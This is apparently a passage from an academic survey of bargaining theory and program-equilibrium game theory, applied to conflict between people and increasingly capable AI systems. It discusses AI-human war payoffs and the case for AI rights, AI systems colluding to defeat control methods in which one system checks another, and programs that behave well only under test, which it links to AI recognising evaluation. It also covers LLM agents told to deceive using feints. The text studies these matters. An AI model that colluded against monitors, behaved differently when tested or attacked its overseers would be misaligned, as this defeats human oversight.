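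Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, applies this to threats against weak states. A target that gives in may get a reputation for giving in, and it takes this into account when deciding whether to resist. A challenger that understands this can ask for less or offer something in return, and the target will then agree. But Sechser argues that powerful challengers are more likely to underestimate how much the target cares about its reputation, and so to compensate it too little.

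In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser later worked out how a target should respond if another demand might follow. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the challenger has an even chance of winning a fight. Fighting would cost a tough target 10 and a weak one 30, so a weak target expects 20 from fighting and would concede up to 80 in a single dispute. Now suppose there is a 50% chance of a second dispute over a prize of the same value. If the weak target concedes today, the challenger learns that it is weak and will demand 80 next time. If it fights, the challenger takes it for a tough target and will demand only 60. Resisting is therefore worth an extra 20 half the time, or 10 on average, so the weak target will now concede no more than 70. The challenger would like to promise not to use what it learns, but it would have no reason to keep that promise.

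In both works, Sechser examines the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. To protect Leningrad from a German attack, Stalin demanded islands in the Gulf of Finland, a naval base at Hankö and a new border on the Karelian isthmus. At one point Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and asked about one island after another to find out how much Finland would give up. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland ceded more than Stalin had originally demanded, but perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers had died.

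The case fits more than one explanation. The Finns may have feared showing that they would yield, as in Sechser's model. But Fearon uses the same crisis to illustrate a shift in power, because the territory was useful in war and the Finns thought Stalin would use it to press them for more. In both explanations, the Soviet Union could not convince Finland that its demands would stop there.

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The targets complied fully in 87 cases, or 41.4%.

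| Challenger | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

These figures are consistent with the argument of *Goliath's Curse* but do not establish it. Strong states may fail more often because they ask for more, and weak ones may make threats only when they expect them to work. Sechser says the comparisons do not replace a fuller statistical analysis, and he notes that Beardsley and Asal found in 2009 that states with a nuclear advantage tend to win crises more often. The credibility of the threat also seems to matter. Threats succeeded 50% of the time when the challenger made a show of force and 12.5% of the time when it did not.

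### Making the promise binding

In the two-period example, if nothing can make the rising side hand over 30 tomorrow, it could give up some of its future strength instead. If its chance of winning tomorrow were 60% rather than 80%, the declining side's war value tomorrow would be 20, and peace would be worth as much to the declining side as fighting today. The rising side would end up with 80 instead of 40. Fearon suggests that this explains the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. The remedy fails if the strength comes from something the rising side can't give away, such as a skilled population, or if it could secretly rebuild what it gave up.

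A third party could punish the rising side for breaking its word. The penalty only has to exceed the 30 that the rising side would save, so the enforcer doesn't need to be able to win a war against it. But the enforcer must be willing to act tomorrow, when the rising side is stronger and may be able to offer the enforcer more. A government does not always solve the problem either. Powell finds the same condition in models of coups, civil wars and the design of government policy, where one Congress cannot bind the next.

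The rising side could also hand over a hostage or a deposit that it loses if it breaks the promise. A deposit worth more than 30 to the rising side would be enough, provided it can't take the deposit back by force tomorrow. But if the deposit is money, the rising side could pay 30 today instead of making a promise. A hostage is more useful when it is worth a great deal to the giver and little to the holder, as a king's son might be. The holder then has little reason to keep the hostage after the promise has been fulfilled.

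Trading in small stages limits what either side can lose at once. Suppose a seller sends goods worth 100 in ten equal lots and the buyer pays for each lot when it arrives. A buyer who cheats gains only 10 and loses the rest of the trade. But if both know which lot is the last, the buyer has no reason to pay for it, so the seller won't send it. The ninth lot then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it and every earlier lot, so the seller sends nothing. Staging works better when neither side knows exactly when the dealings will end.

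Small stages can also help when the concessions themselves shift power. Powell describes a 1996 result by Fearon in which a state gives up territory piece by piece, and each piece makes its rival stronger and leads to another demand. The two never fight as long as a small piece changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The weaker state may lose a great deal, but at no point would it do better by fighting. The result fails if one piece, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. In Powell's version, if war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, a jump of about 25 percentage points makes war certain. Stages also don't help if the rising side grows stronger whatever the two sides agree to.

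Repeated dealing can make a promise worth keeping without any enforcer. Suppose each side gets k in every period while both keep an agreement. A side that breaks it gets b once, and then s in every later period because the other side stops cooperating. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

δ ≥ (b − k)/(b − s).

If keeping the agreement pays 50 a period, breaking it pays 80 once, and each period after that pays 20, the agreement holds only if δ is at least one half. A side that is growing stronger loses less when cooperation ends. If it could get 45 a period on its own instead of 20, δ would have to be at least 0.86, and if it could get more than 50, no amount of patience would sustain the agreement. Fearon adds that repetition does not help gunslingers, because a victim who has been shot in the back cannot retaliate. It does not help in the two-period example either, because no period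 follows the second.

### Bargains with AI systems that keep improving

Goldstein argues that people could become the declining side. AI systems have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power to train them. They have also sometimes gained abilities abruptly, and they may increasingly be used to improve AI itself. He expects that AI systems' chances of winning a conflict with people would rise over time, perhaps very quickly, so people could not rely on a bargain struck today.

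Some of the bargains would be about power itself. An AI system might want the right to improve itself, and people might want to be able to switch it off. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing limited improvement allows a limited shift in power. That seems too pessimistic if improvement is gradual, since Fearon's result on territory suggests that two sides can trade small amounts of power without fighting. Goldstein cites that result and worries most about sudden jumps. But a jump in a test score may not raise the chance of winning a war by as much, and by Powell's condition, even a large jump in that chance makes war unavoidable only if war is not too destructive.

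Goldstein recommends limiting increases in AI capabilities. In the two-period example, the rising side had to restrain itself, but with AI, the declining side is people, who are building their own rival and could stop. Stopping is difficult because many companies and governments are involved, and each may gain by continuing while the others hold back.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose a different remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They model humanity and an AI system with conflicting goals as two players that can each attack the other or leave it alone. The table lists humanity's payoff first.

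| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People leave AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Each side could then rely on the other's promises in trade, and an attacker would lose the future gains from trading.

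Under the figures in the table, peace becomes stable if each side expects more than 2,000 from trade that an attack would end. If trade is worth 3,000, for example, a side that keeps the peace gets 6,000 when the other does the same, compared with 5,000 for attacking. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Each side should keep the peace here only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Legal rights could therefore make peace possible, but they would not guarantee it.

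A more serious objection is that the rights do not stop the balance of power from shifting. Salib and Goldstein's argument is about AI systems of moderate power, which people have some chance of defeating. As these systems improve, they may need human labour less and have a better chance of winning a conflict, which would make trade less valuable to them and an attack more attractive. Owning property could speed up the shift by letting them buy more computing power. People who foresaw this would have the same reason to attack early as the declining side in the two-period example.

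It is also unclear who would enforce the contracts. The courts would belong to one of the two parties, so an AI system would have to trust people not to repeal its rights when that became convenient. If AI systems later became stronger than the governments behind those courts, people would have to trust the systems to obey court rulings. The proposal looks most promising while both sides would lose by ignoring the courts, and they might use that period to build up trade or find better ways to enforce agreements.

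## Agents that read each other's code, wholly or in part

Two agents could trust each other's promises without a court if each could read the procedure the other will use to decide whether to keep them. Each could make its own restraint depend on what it read, so an agent that planned to cheat would reveal its plan. Computer programs can do this in principle, because one program can take another's code as input. Researchers first worked out what such programs could achieve if each saw all of the other's code, and have since begun to study how much they can still achieve when each sees only part of it.

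### Submitting a program instead of a move

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
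|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 and 2 | −1 and 3 |
| Player defects | 3 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. Both therefore defect and get 0, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated. Fearon's two gunslingers have the same problem.

In a program game, the players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the text of the other and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 article by Howard and its further formal development to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. The model assumes that the text each program reads is the program that runs, which would have to be verified.

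Tennenholtz's example program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player submits a different program instead, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of a game played only once, with no outside enforcer.

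This program's weakness is that it compares text rather than behaviour. If two programmers wrote it independently and one named a variable differently, the two programs would do the same thing in every situation, but they would defect against each other because their texts differ. Opaque agents that meet for the first time are unlikely to have agreed on a text, so they need programs that respond to what the other program will do.

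### Cooperating on proof

A program could instead search for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) developed this approach for programs with unlimited time. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that search only for proofs up to some maximum length. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, such a program never cooperates with a defector, so nobody can exploit it.

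Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. Each cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will, and the other is looking for the same proof. Both searches succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

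Let P be the claim that the program cooperates with its copy. If P has a short enough proof, the program will find that proof and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this conditional from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both copies then find the proof and cooperate.

The theorem may seem to produce a proof out of nothing. Its own proof relies on a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose for a moment that L is provable. The system can then prove what L asserts, and it can also prove that L is provable, because it can check its own proofs. Together these yield a proof of P, and P is therefore true, by the conditional that the system has already established. So if L is provable, P is true. But that is exactly what L asserts, which means that this argument is a proof of L. L is therefore provable, and P follows. (With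 a limit on length, one must also check that the proofs stay short enough, which is why the result needs a large limit.)

By the same reasoning, a program that looks more generous can end up defecting against a copy of itself. This program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. When it faces a copy, the claim "this program defects" is self-fulfilling in the same way, so both copies find a proof of it and defect. The program's choice also depends on how long a proof it can search for. Critch and colleagues point out that if it searches only proofs of up to 10 characters, it will cooperate with a program that always defects, because the proof of that simple fact is longer. With a limit of a billion characters, it would find the proof and defect.

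Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry argument to solve, for their proof system, the open problem of what happens when the suspicious program meets the generous one. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program gives the other. The same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' proof searches mirror each other and the programs must choose opposite actions. The suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the generous one cooperates.

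Agents that can read all of each other's code may still find it hard to predict what will happen, since even specialists can misjudge such cases. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection, and stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everyone once its limit on proof length is large enough. The program defects once it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the other defects", and that claim is then true simply because the program doesn't cooperate.

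### Cooperating after a simulation

Proofs are also impractical when the other program is something like a large neural network, whose text consists of millions of numbers. It may be easier to run such a program than to prove anything about it. But if two programs each begin by simulating the other, neither simulation ever ends.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that move. He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

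Two copies of this program always cooperate with each other. The first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated copies cooperates without running a simulation, and every copy above it in the chain does the same. If e is 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average.

Suppose now that one player submits a different program, which cooperates with probability q when it faces the simulating program. The simulating program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q. Since receiving cooperation is worth 3 and giving it costs 1, the player that switched expects

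3[e + (1 − e)q] − q = 3e + (2 − 3e)q.

If e is less than 2/3, this increases with q, so the player does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. If e is exactly 2/3, it gets 2 whatever it does. If e is more than 2/3, it can get 3e, which is more than 2, by always defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable as long as e is at most 2/3. A smaller e reduces the payoff from defecting, so a program that always defects gets only 0.3 when e is 0.1, but it also makes the chain of simulations longer.

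This program's decision depends on how the other program behaves, not on how its code is written. This approach works only if the simulated program can't tell that it is being simulated. A program that could tell would cooperate whenever it was simulated and defect in the real interaction. In the model, this can't happen because the simulated program receives exactly the same input as the real one.

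Simulation also becomes harder with more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that if each program simulates two others with probability 1 − e, every simulation starts 2 − 2e new ones on average. When e is below one half, this average exceeds one, and the simulations can multiply without end. Simulating one randomly chosen player doesn't always help, because a program that sees a player defect may not know whether that player started it or was punishing someone else. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation remain. They prove that without a shared sequence, programs of this kind cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can.

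### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz's programs can support a very wide range of outcomes. Game theorists call a result that describes such a range a folk theorem. As Cooper and colleagues state Tennenholtz's version, program equilibria can produce a set of payoffs if and only if the players can reach those payoffs by choosing their moves independently, at random if they like, and each player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

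In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the minimax payoff is 0, because a player whose opponent defects can always defect too. Suppose the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates 40% of the time. On average, the first gets 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 and the second gets 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. To make this an equilibrium, each player submits a program that cooperates at its assigned rate if the other program is the expected one and defects otherwise. The first player gets much less than the second, but it would get at most 0 by submitting any other program.

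The theorem leaves the same gap in the dispute over a prize of 100. If both sides know that the rival is weak and each can force a fight, programs can support any peaceful split in the bargaining range, which gives the rival between 20 and 60. Suppose the challenger submits a program that settles on 25 for the rival if it meets the matching program, and fights any other. The rival submits a program that does the same with 55. The two programs don't match, so they fight. Schelling described the same problem with letters that cross in the post.

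A rival's program may also reveal its rule for accepting offers without revealing how strong the rival is. Programs that disclose private facts only under certain conditions address this problem, and they belong with verification methods.

The bad outcomes of the ordinary game also remain. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither gains by switching. To see which equilibrium players might reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of programs drawn from a library of eight, including some that always cooperate, always defect, search for proofs, or simulate their opponents against some simple program. In each simulation, programs that earned more than average became more common.

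All 1,000 populations started from random mixtures of programs and ended in full cooperation. The suspicious proof-searching program survived in every one, usually alongside programs that defectors could have exploited if those programs had been alone. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs designed to defect only against one particular proof-searching program, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation. These results are encouraging for the cooperative equilibrium, but they depend on a small set of programs that the researchers chose.

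### When a program sees only part of its rival

Real agents rarely see each other's full code. A company might let others query its AI model without revealing the model's weights, or an agent might know only that another agent comes from the same developer. To represent such cases, Duclaux and colleagues suppose that a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A fixed rule, which they call a transparency map, determines the belief from the program the opponent actually submits.

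At one extreme, the belief assigns 100% probability to the opponent's true program, as in Tennenholtz's game. At the other, the program receives the same belief whatever the opponent has submitted, so it gets no information about the opponent, and its player might as well choose a move directly.

Any program written for full transparency can be adapted to use beliefs. The adapted program works out which candidates on the list it would cooperate with and adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. With a caution of 0.8, for example, the adapted proof-searching program cooperates if it assigns at least 80% probability to programs that it can prove would cooperate with it.

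An opponent can exploit this rule even though the original program was safe. Suppose the cautious program assigns 85% probability to a friendly program and 15% to a treacherous one, whichever of the two it actually faces. It then cooperates with both. Every proof it found is correct, but against the treacherous program it gets −1 and the opponent gets 3. The rule also checks how each candidate would act if it knew exactly which program it faced, while the actual opponent may have only a vague belief about that.

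### Deviations that nobody can see

The example works because the treacherous program looks the same as the friendly one. To generalize this, Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every belief that program might receive and every possible action, it could submit another program that takes that action and looks the same to its opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which players don't choose programs at random) are exactly the pure equilibria of the ordinary game.

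To prove this, suppose that in some program equilibrium a player's action is not a best response to the opponent's action. The player could then submit a program that takes a better action but looks the same to the opponent's program. The opponent's program would receive the same belief and act the same way, so the player would gain, which means the original pair was not an equilibrium. Conversely, any equilibrium of the ordinary game remains an equilibrium when each player submits a program that always plays that player's equilibrium action.

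In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. The two gunslingers could read thousands of lines about each other's habits and values and still shoot, if neither could see the line that decides when to draw.

How much of its code an agent reveals therefore matters less than whether the revealed part restricts what the agent can do. A few lines may be enough if they block a particular action and nothing elsewhere can override them, but seeing 99% of a program is no use to an observer if the missing 1% can reverse any decision. This problem differs from noise in observing a first move because it can arise even when the observer reads the revealed code with perfect accuracy.

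The condition is hard to meet because it must hold for every program, belief and action. It always fails under full transparency, because any change to a program is visible. When some deviations are visible and others are not, the theorem does not determine whether cooperation is possible.

Black-box testing, in which an observer runs a program on chosen inputs without reading it, is an important example. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player can submit a program that behaves well on every test input and does something else on all the others, so even a thousand successful tests don't rule this out. Testing can deter players from submitting such a program only if the program can't distinguish the real situation from a test. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

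Suppose a program can't tell tests from real situations because the tester draws both at random from the same source. If the program misbehaves in 1% of situations, it passes 300 tests only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so random testing can expose frequent misbehaviour. But a program that misbehaves in one situation in 10,000 passes 300 tests 97% of the time, and that one situation may be the only one that matters. A challenger that wants to know whether a rival will attack during a crisis can't easily draw crises at random.

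### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also measured what happens between the two extremes, using the same eight programs and payoffs. They defined a transparency level as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. The level ranges from 0, where all eight programs remain equally likely, to 1, where only the true one remains. A level of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as three equally likely programs.

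The beliefs are of two kinds. Behavioural beliefs give more probability to programs that act like the true one against the other programs in the library, while syntactic beliefs give more probability to programs with similarly structured code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural beliefs | Syntactic beliefs |
|---|---|---|
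| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With behavioural beliefs and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population above the threshold ended there.

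The pattern had two exceptions. With behavioural beliefs, populations neither cooperated fully nor settled on defection in three narrow ranges of low transparency: 0.03 for a caution of 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 for 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 for 0.9. Populations in these ranges cycled among four programs, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time on average.

The other exception comes from an unsolved problem in logic. In two of the pairings between programs, the outcome depends on whether the proof system can show, within a given length, that a search of the same length will find nothing. The figures above assume that it can't. If it can, the more cautious programs no longer have a single threshold. Full cooperation is then possible over some ranges of low transparency as well as at high transparency, but not in between, so more transparency could destroy cooperation as well as create it.

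The thresholds may also result more from the cautious rule than from missing information. In both families of beliefs, the true program always receives the highest probability, because no program is closer to it than itself. A program that treated the most likely candidate as its opponent would therefore identify its opponent correctly at any transparency above zero. The programs in the experiment failed to cooperate at low transparency because they added up probabilities instead. Real observers often have evidence that points to the wrong program, a case the experiment doesn't cover.

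Duclaux and colleagues are mainly interested in the danger of cooperation. Some methods for controlling AI systems have one system check or argue against another, and these methods fail if the two systems collude. If the pattern carries over to such systems, a designer might want to limit what the systems can learn about each other. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their small programs and neural networks.

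### Similarity scores

An agent may not need a full belief about its opponent if it can learn how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues let each program observe a single number that measures its difference from the other. A natural policy is to cooperate if the difference is below some threshold and defect if above. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it is rational to be more cooperative towards a similar opponent than a different one.

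In the dilemma above, suppose two copies of this policy see a difference below the threshold 90% of the time. Each then cooperates 90% of the time and gets 1.8 on average. If a program that always defects looks similar 20% of the time, it gets 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so its owner would do better to submit the policy. Defecting would be better only if the defector looked similar more than 60% of the time.

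This policy tolerates small differences in code, unlike the exact-copy program, and it needs no proofs. But the score has to change when behaviour does. If a player could make its program defect without changing the score, the defection would go undetected and cooperation would collapse. A score that counts matching lines of code is easy to exploit, because changing a single line may make a program defect while barely changing the score. Similarity alone also doesn't imply cooperation, since two identical programs may both always defect.

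*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses similarity differently, to describe how language models seem to reason when they learn that they face a similar model. In its theory, an agent assumes that if it changes its strategy, the other will make the same change with probability b. When b is 0, the theory's equilibria are the ordinary ones. In the dilemma above, an agent that defects from mutual cooperation gets 3 if the other still cooperates and 0 if the other defects too, so it expects 3(1 − b) from defecting. When b is above one third, this is less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation, so it continues to cooperate. The paper gives thresholds of one half and two thirds for other games.

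This assumption is reasonable if the two agents tend to decide alike, perhaps because they are copies of one model facing the same question. But it doesn't protect a cooperator from an opponent that merely resembles it, because an opponent that can change its decision independently can defect and collect 3. The similarity score in the previous example protects a cooperator better, because it changes when the opponent's program does.

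### Paying to simulate the other side

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study games in which only one player can simulate the other. Simulating lowers that player's payoff by c but lets it learn the other's move before choosing its own. They assume the simulating player then makes whatever move is best for itself, so it cannot carry out a threat that would hurt itself.

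Under this assumption, simulation is useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the best response to either move. Oesterheld's simulating program could sustain cooperation there only because its player had committed it to copying the other's move. Simulation is more useful when a player wants to cooperate with an honest partner and avoid a dishonest one.

Suppose a buyer can trust a seller or walk away. If the buyer trusts an honest seller, both get 2. If the seller cheats, the buyer loses 1 and the seller gets 3. If the buyer walks away, both get 0. A trusted seller gets more by cheating, so without simulation the buyer walks away.

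Now suppose the buyer can simulate the seller at a cost of 0.2 and, if it does, trusts the seller only if the simulation shows that the seller is honest. If the seller were always honest, the buyer would save the 0.2 by trusting it without a simulation, and the seller could then cheat. In the equilibrium with trade, the seller therefore cheats 20% of the time, which makes the buyer indifferent between simulating and trusting without a simulation. The buyer simulates one third of the time, which makes the seller indifferent between honesty and cheating. The buyer expects 1.4 and the seller 2, compared with 0 each if simulation were impossible.

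In this example, the seller's rate of cheating equals the cost of simulation, so the seller cheats less as that cost falls. If the cost were above two thirds, the buyer would walk away again. A similarity score works best between agents built alike, while simulation can work on an agent of any design, provided that the simulator has a faithful copy that can't tell it is a copy.

### Language models in games with readable code

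Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, and having a network's weights is very different from understanding what it will do. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary source code, which language models can read and revise. Their method succeeded in several simple coordination games and in a foraging task on a grid. These tasks reward cooperation, so the results are little evidence of how the method would work between agents with opposed interests.

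Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could understand a strategy from its code. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Other models improved a great deal when asked to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40% to 80% on the original code. The models did worse on programs that made random choices.

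These are good scores for models more than a year old, but the test only asked whether a program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, and a program that does may still exploit other players. The programs also came from a public library, and their authors had no reason to mislead anyone reading them. A player that knew which programs a model tended to misread could submit one of those, and the model's average accuracy would then offer little protection.

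In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in matches of ten stages. At every stage, each agent submitted a program that could read the other program's code during play, and the two programs played ten rounds. From the second stage on, an agent could also study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped.

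They used two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a Coin Game in which players move around a grid and pick up coins of two colours. In the Coin Game, a player loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of its colour. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly used feints, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. They still didn't do much better than their opponents. The honest agents relied mostly on defensive measures and lost only a moderate amount to the others.

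The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate evolution among the three kinds of agent. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff maximisers always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-honest population and an all-deceptive population were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mixture.

It is hard to tell how much the readable code contributed to cooperation. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and converged on variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves and can sustain cooperation between players that see no code. The agents still adapted to each other between stages, and a language model judged that more than 90% of the later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous program.

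Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 study by Adrian Hutter in which agents trained by reinforcement learning did not converge on cooperation, even though they were transparent to each other. Transparency makes cooperative equilibria possible but does not ensure that agents will find one.

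## Verifying a rival without full inspection

An agent can rely on reading a rival's code only if that code is what controls the rival's actions. Suppose the rival shows the challenger a program that accepts 40 and never attacks. The challenger can check every line and still learn nothing about a second program, on another machine, that will attack as soon as the challenger sends its army home.

### Telling a true copy from a fake

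An AI system could send its rival a copy of itself to inspect, or let the rival read its code on the machine it is using to negotiate. Direct access gives better evidence than a sent copy, but a more powerful system might have prepared a modified version to run on that machine during the negotiation. To rule this out, the rival would have to account for every copy, including any that are switched off and set to start on a certain date. Direct access is also dangerous for an honest system that has no copies elsewhere, because the rival might damage it.

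Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature with it. If a system holds its own key, it could sign a false report about its code, so the signature doesn't help a rival verify that code. Something else has to hold the key, such as a third party that runs the machine or a chip that signs only for the code it is running.

Even a complete and genuine copy of a rival's code may not be enough. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that an agent could secretly change its surroundings before it allowed inspection. For example, it might hire mercenaries to attack next month and then erase its record of having done so, leaving nothing hostile in its code for an inspector to find.

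DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that their results depend on an agent being able to show that the code it shares governs its behaviour. They also warn that by sharing its code, an agent may give away private information before the other side has revealed anything. Their main proposal lets an agent keep secrets from an opponent that might exploit them.

### Disclosing secrets on conditions

In this proposal, each agent learns its own type and then chooses a device that reads the other side's device and determines what to reveal and how to act. If the other side's device is the expected one, the agent reveals its type and carries out an agreed plan. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. An agent can withhold its type but cannot prove a false one.

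In the running example, the challenger could bind itself to concede 80 to a rival that proves it is strong and 20 to any other rival. A strong rival would then prefer to prove its strength and receive 80 than to fight, which is worth 60 to it. The table compares this plan with two others when 30% of rivals are strong.

| Challenger's plan | Strong rival's result | Weak rival's result | Challenger's average |
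|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 20 to every rival | 60, after a fight | 20 | 56 |
| Concede 80 for proven strength, 20 otherwise | 80 | 20 | 62 |
| Concede 80 for proven strength, 40 otherwise | 80 | 40 | 48 |

Both plans that reward proof of strength prevent every fight. But a challenger that could make a final offer instead would gain by conceding 20 to weak rivals and lose by conceding 40.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these devices. An equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs if and only if the payoffs meet two conditions. First, they must be feasible, meaning that some plan produces them, where the plan can depend on everyone's true type and on a random signal that all can see. Second, they must give every type at least what it could expect if the others punished it as harshly as they could without knowing its type or revealing theirs. Both peaceful plans in the table meet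 these conditions, so the theorem does not determine which one the agents will choose.

An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges (2013) also required that no type could gain by passing for another. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this condition because their agents verify each other's types. Their devices can therefore secure peace where Fey and Ramsay's theorem shows that no bargaining procedure can guarantee it. For example, when fighting reduces each side's payoff by only 10, no single share satisfies both a strong rival and the challenger. But if strong rivals can prove their strength, they can get 80 while weak ones get 40. The challenger then averages 48, and nobody has a reason to fight.

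Without such a device, a strong rival may refuse to prove its strength, contrary to the unravelling argument, because inspection could also expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) give an example in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*. The rival has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its strength will also learn which. Suppose the challenger would gain 10 and harm the rival by 15 with a sneak attack on the right place, but would lose 15 by attacking the wrong one. The challenger won't attack if both places are equally likely, but it will once it knows the right one. If the challenger makes the final offer, a strong rival that admits inspectors gets 60 and then loses 15 to the attack, leaving it with 45, whereas it would get 60 by refusing inspection and fighting.

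With conditional disclosure, the rival admits inspectors only if the challenger is already bound to concede 80 and leave the weak point alone. The challenger keeps 20, whereas it would get nothing from a fight. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that conditional disclosure would be unnecessary if the rival could prove its strength without exposing its weak point.

A guarantee could also help a rival that would otherwise fight and keep its capability hidden because revealing it would destroy much of its value. This rival would reveal the capability in return for a guaranteed 80, but the guarantee must hold after the challenger has seen the capability, when the challenger most wants to break it. The challenger could then prepare for a fight and expect 50 from bargaining again, compared with only 20 under the guarantee. It would also still know about the capability in any later dispute.

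These devices recognise only an exact match, like Tennenholtz's program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that simulates the others to see whether they would disclose their types and follow the plan. Like Oesterheld's program, it cooperates without checking with a small probability e. A cheater can exploit those cases, but if the highest possible payoff is u, it gains at most

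u[1/(1 − e)² − 1].

With a highest payoff of 100 and an e of 1%, the limit is about 2.

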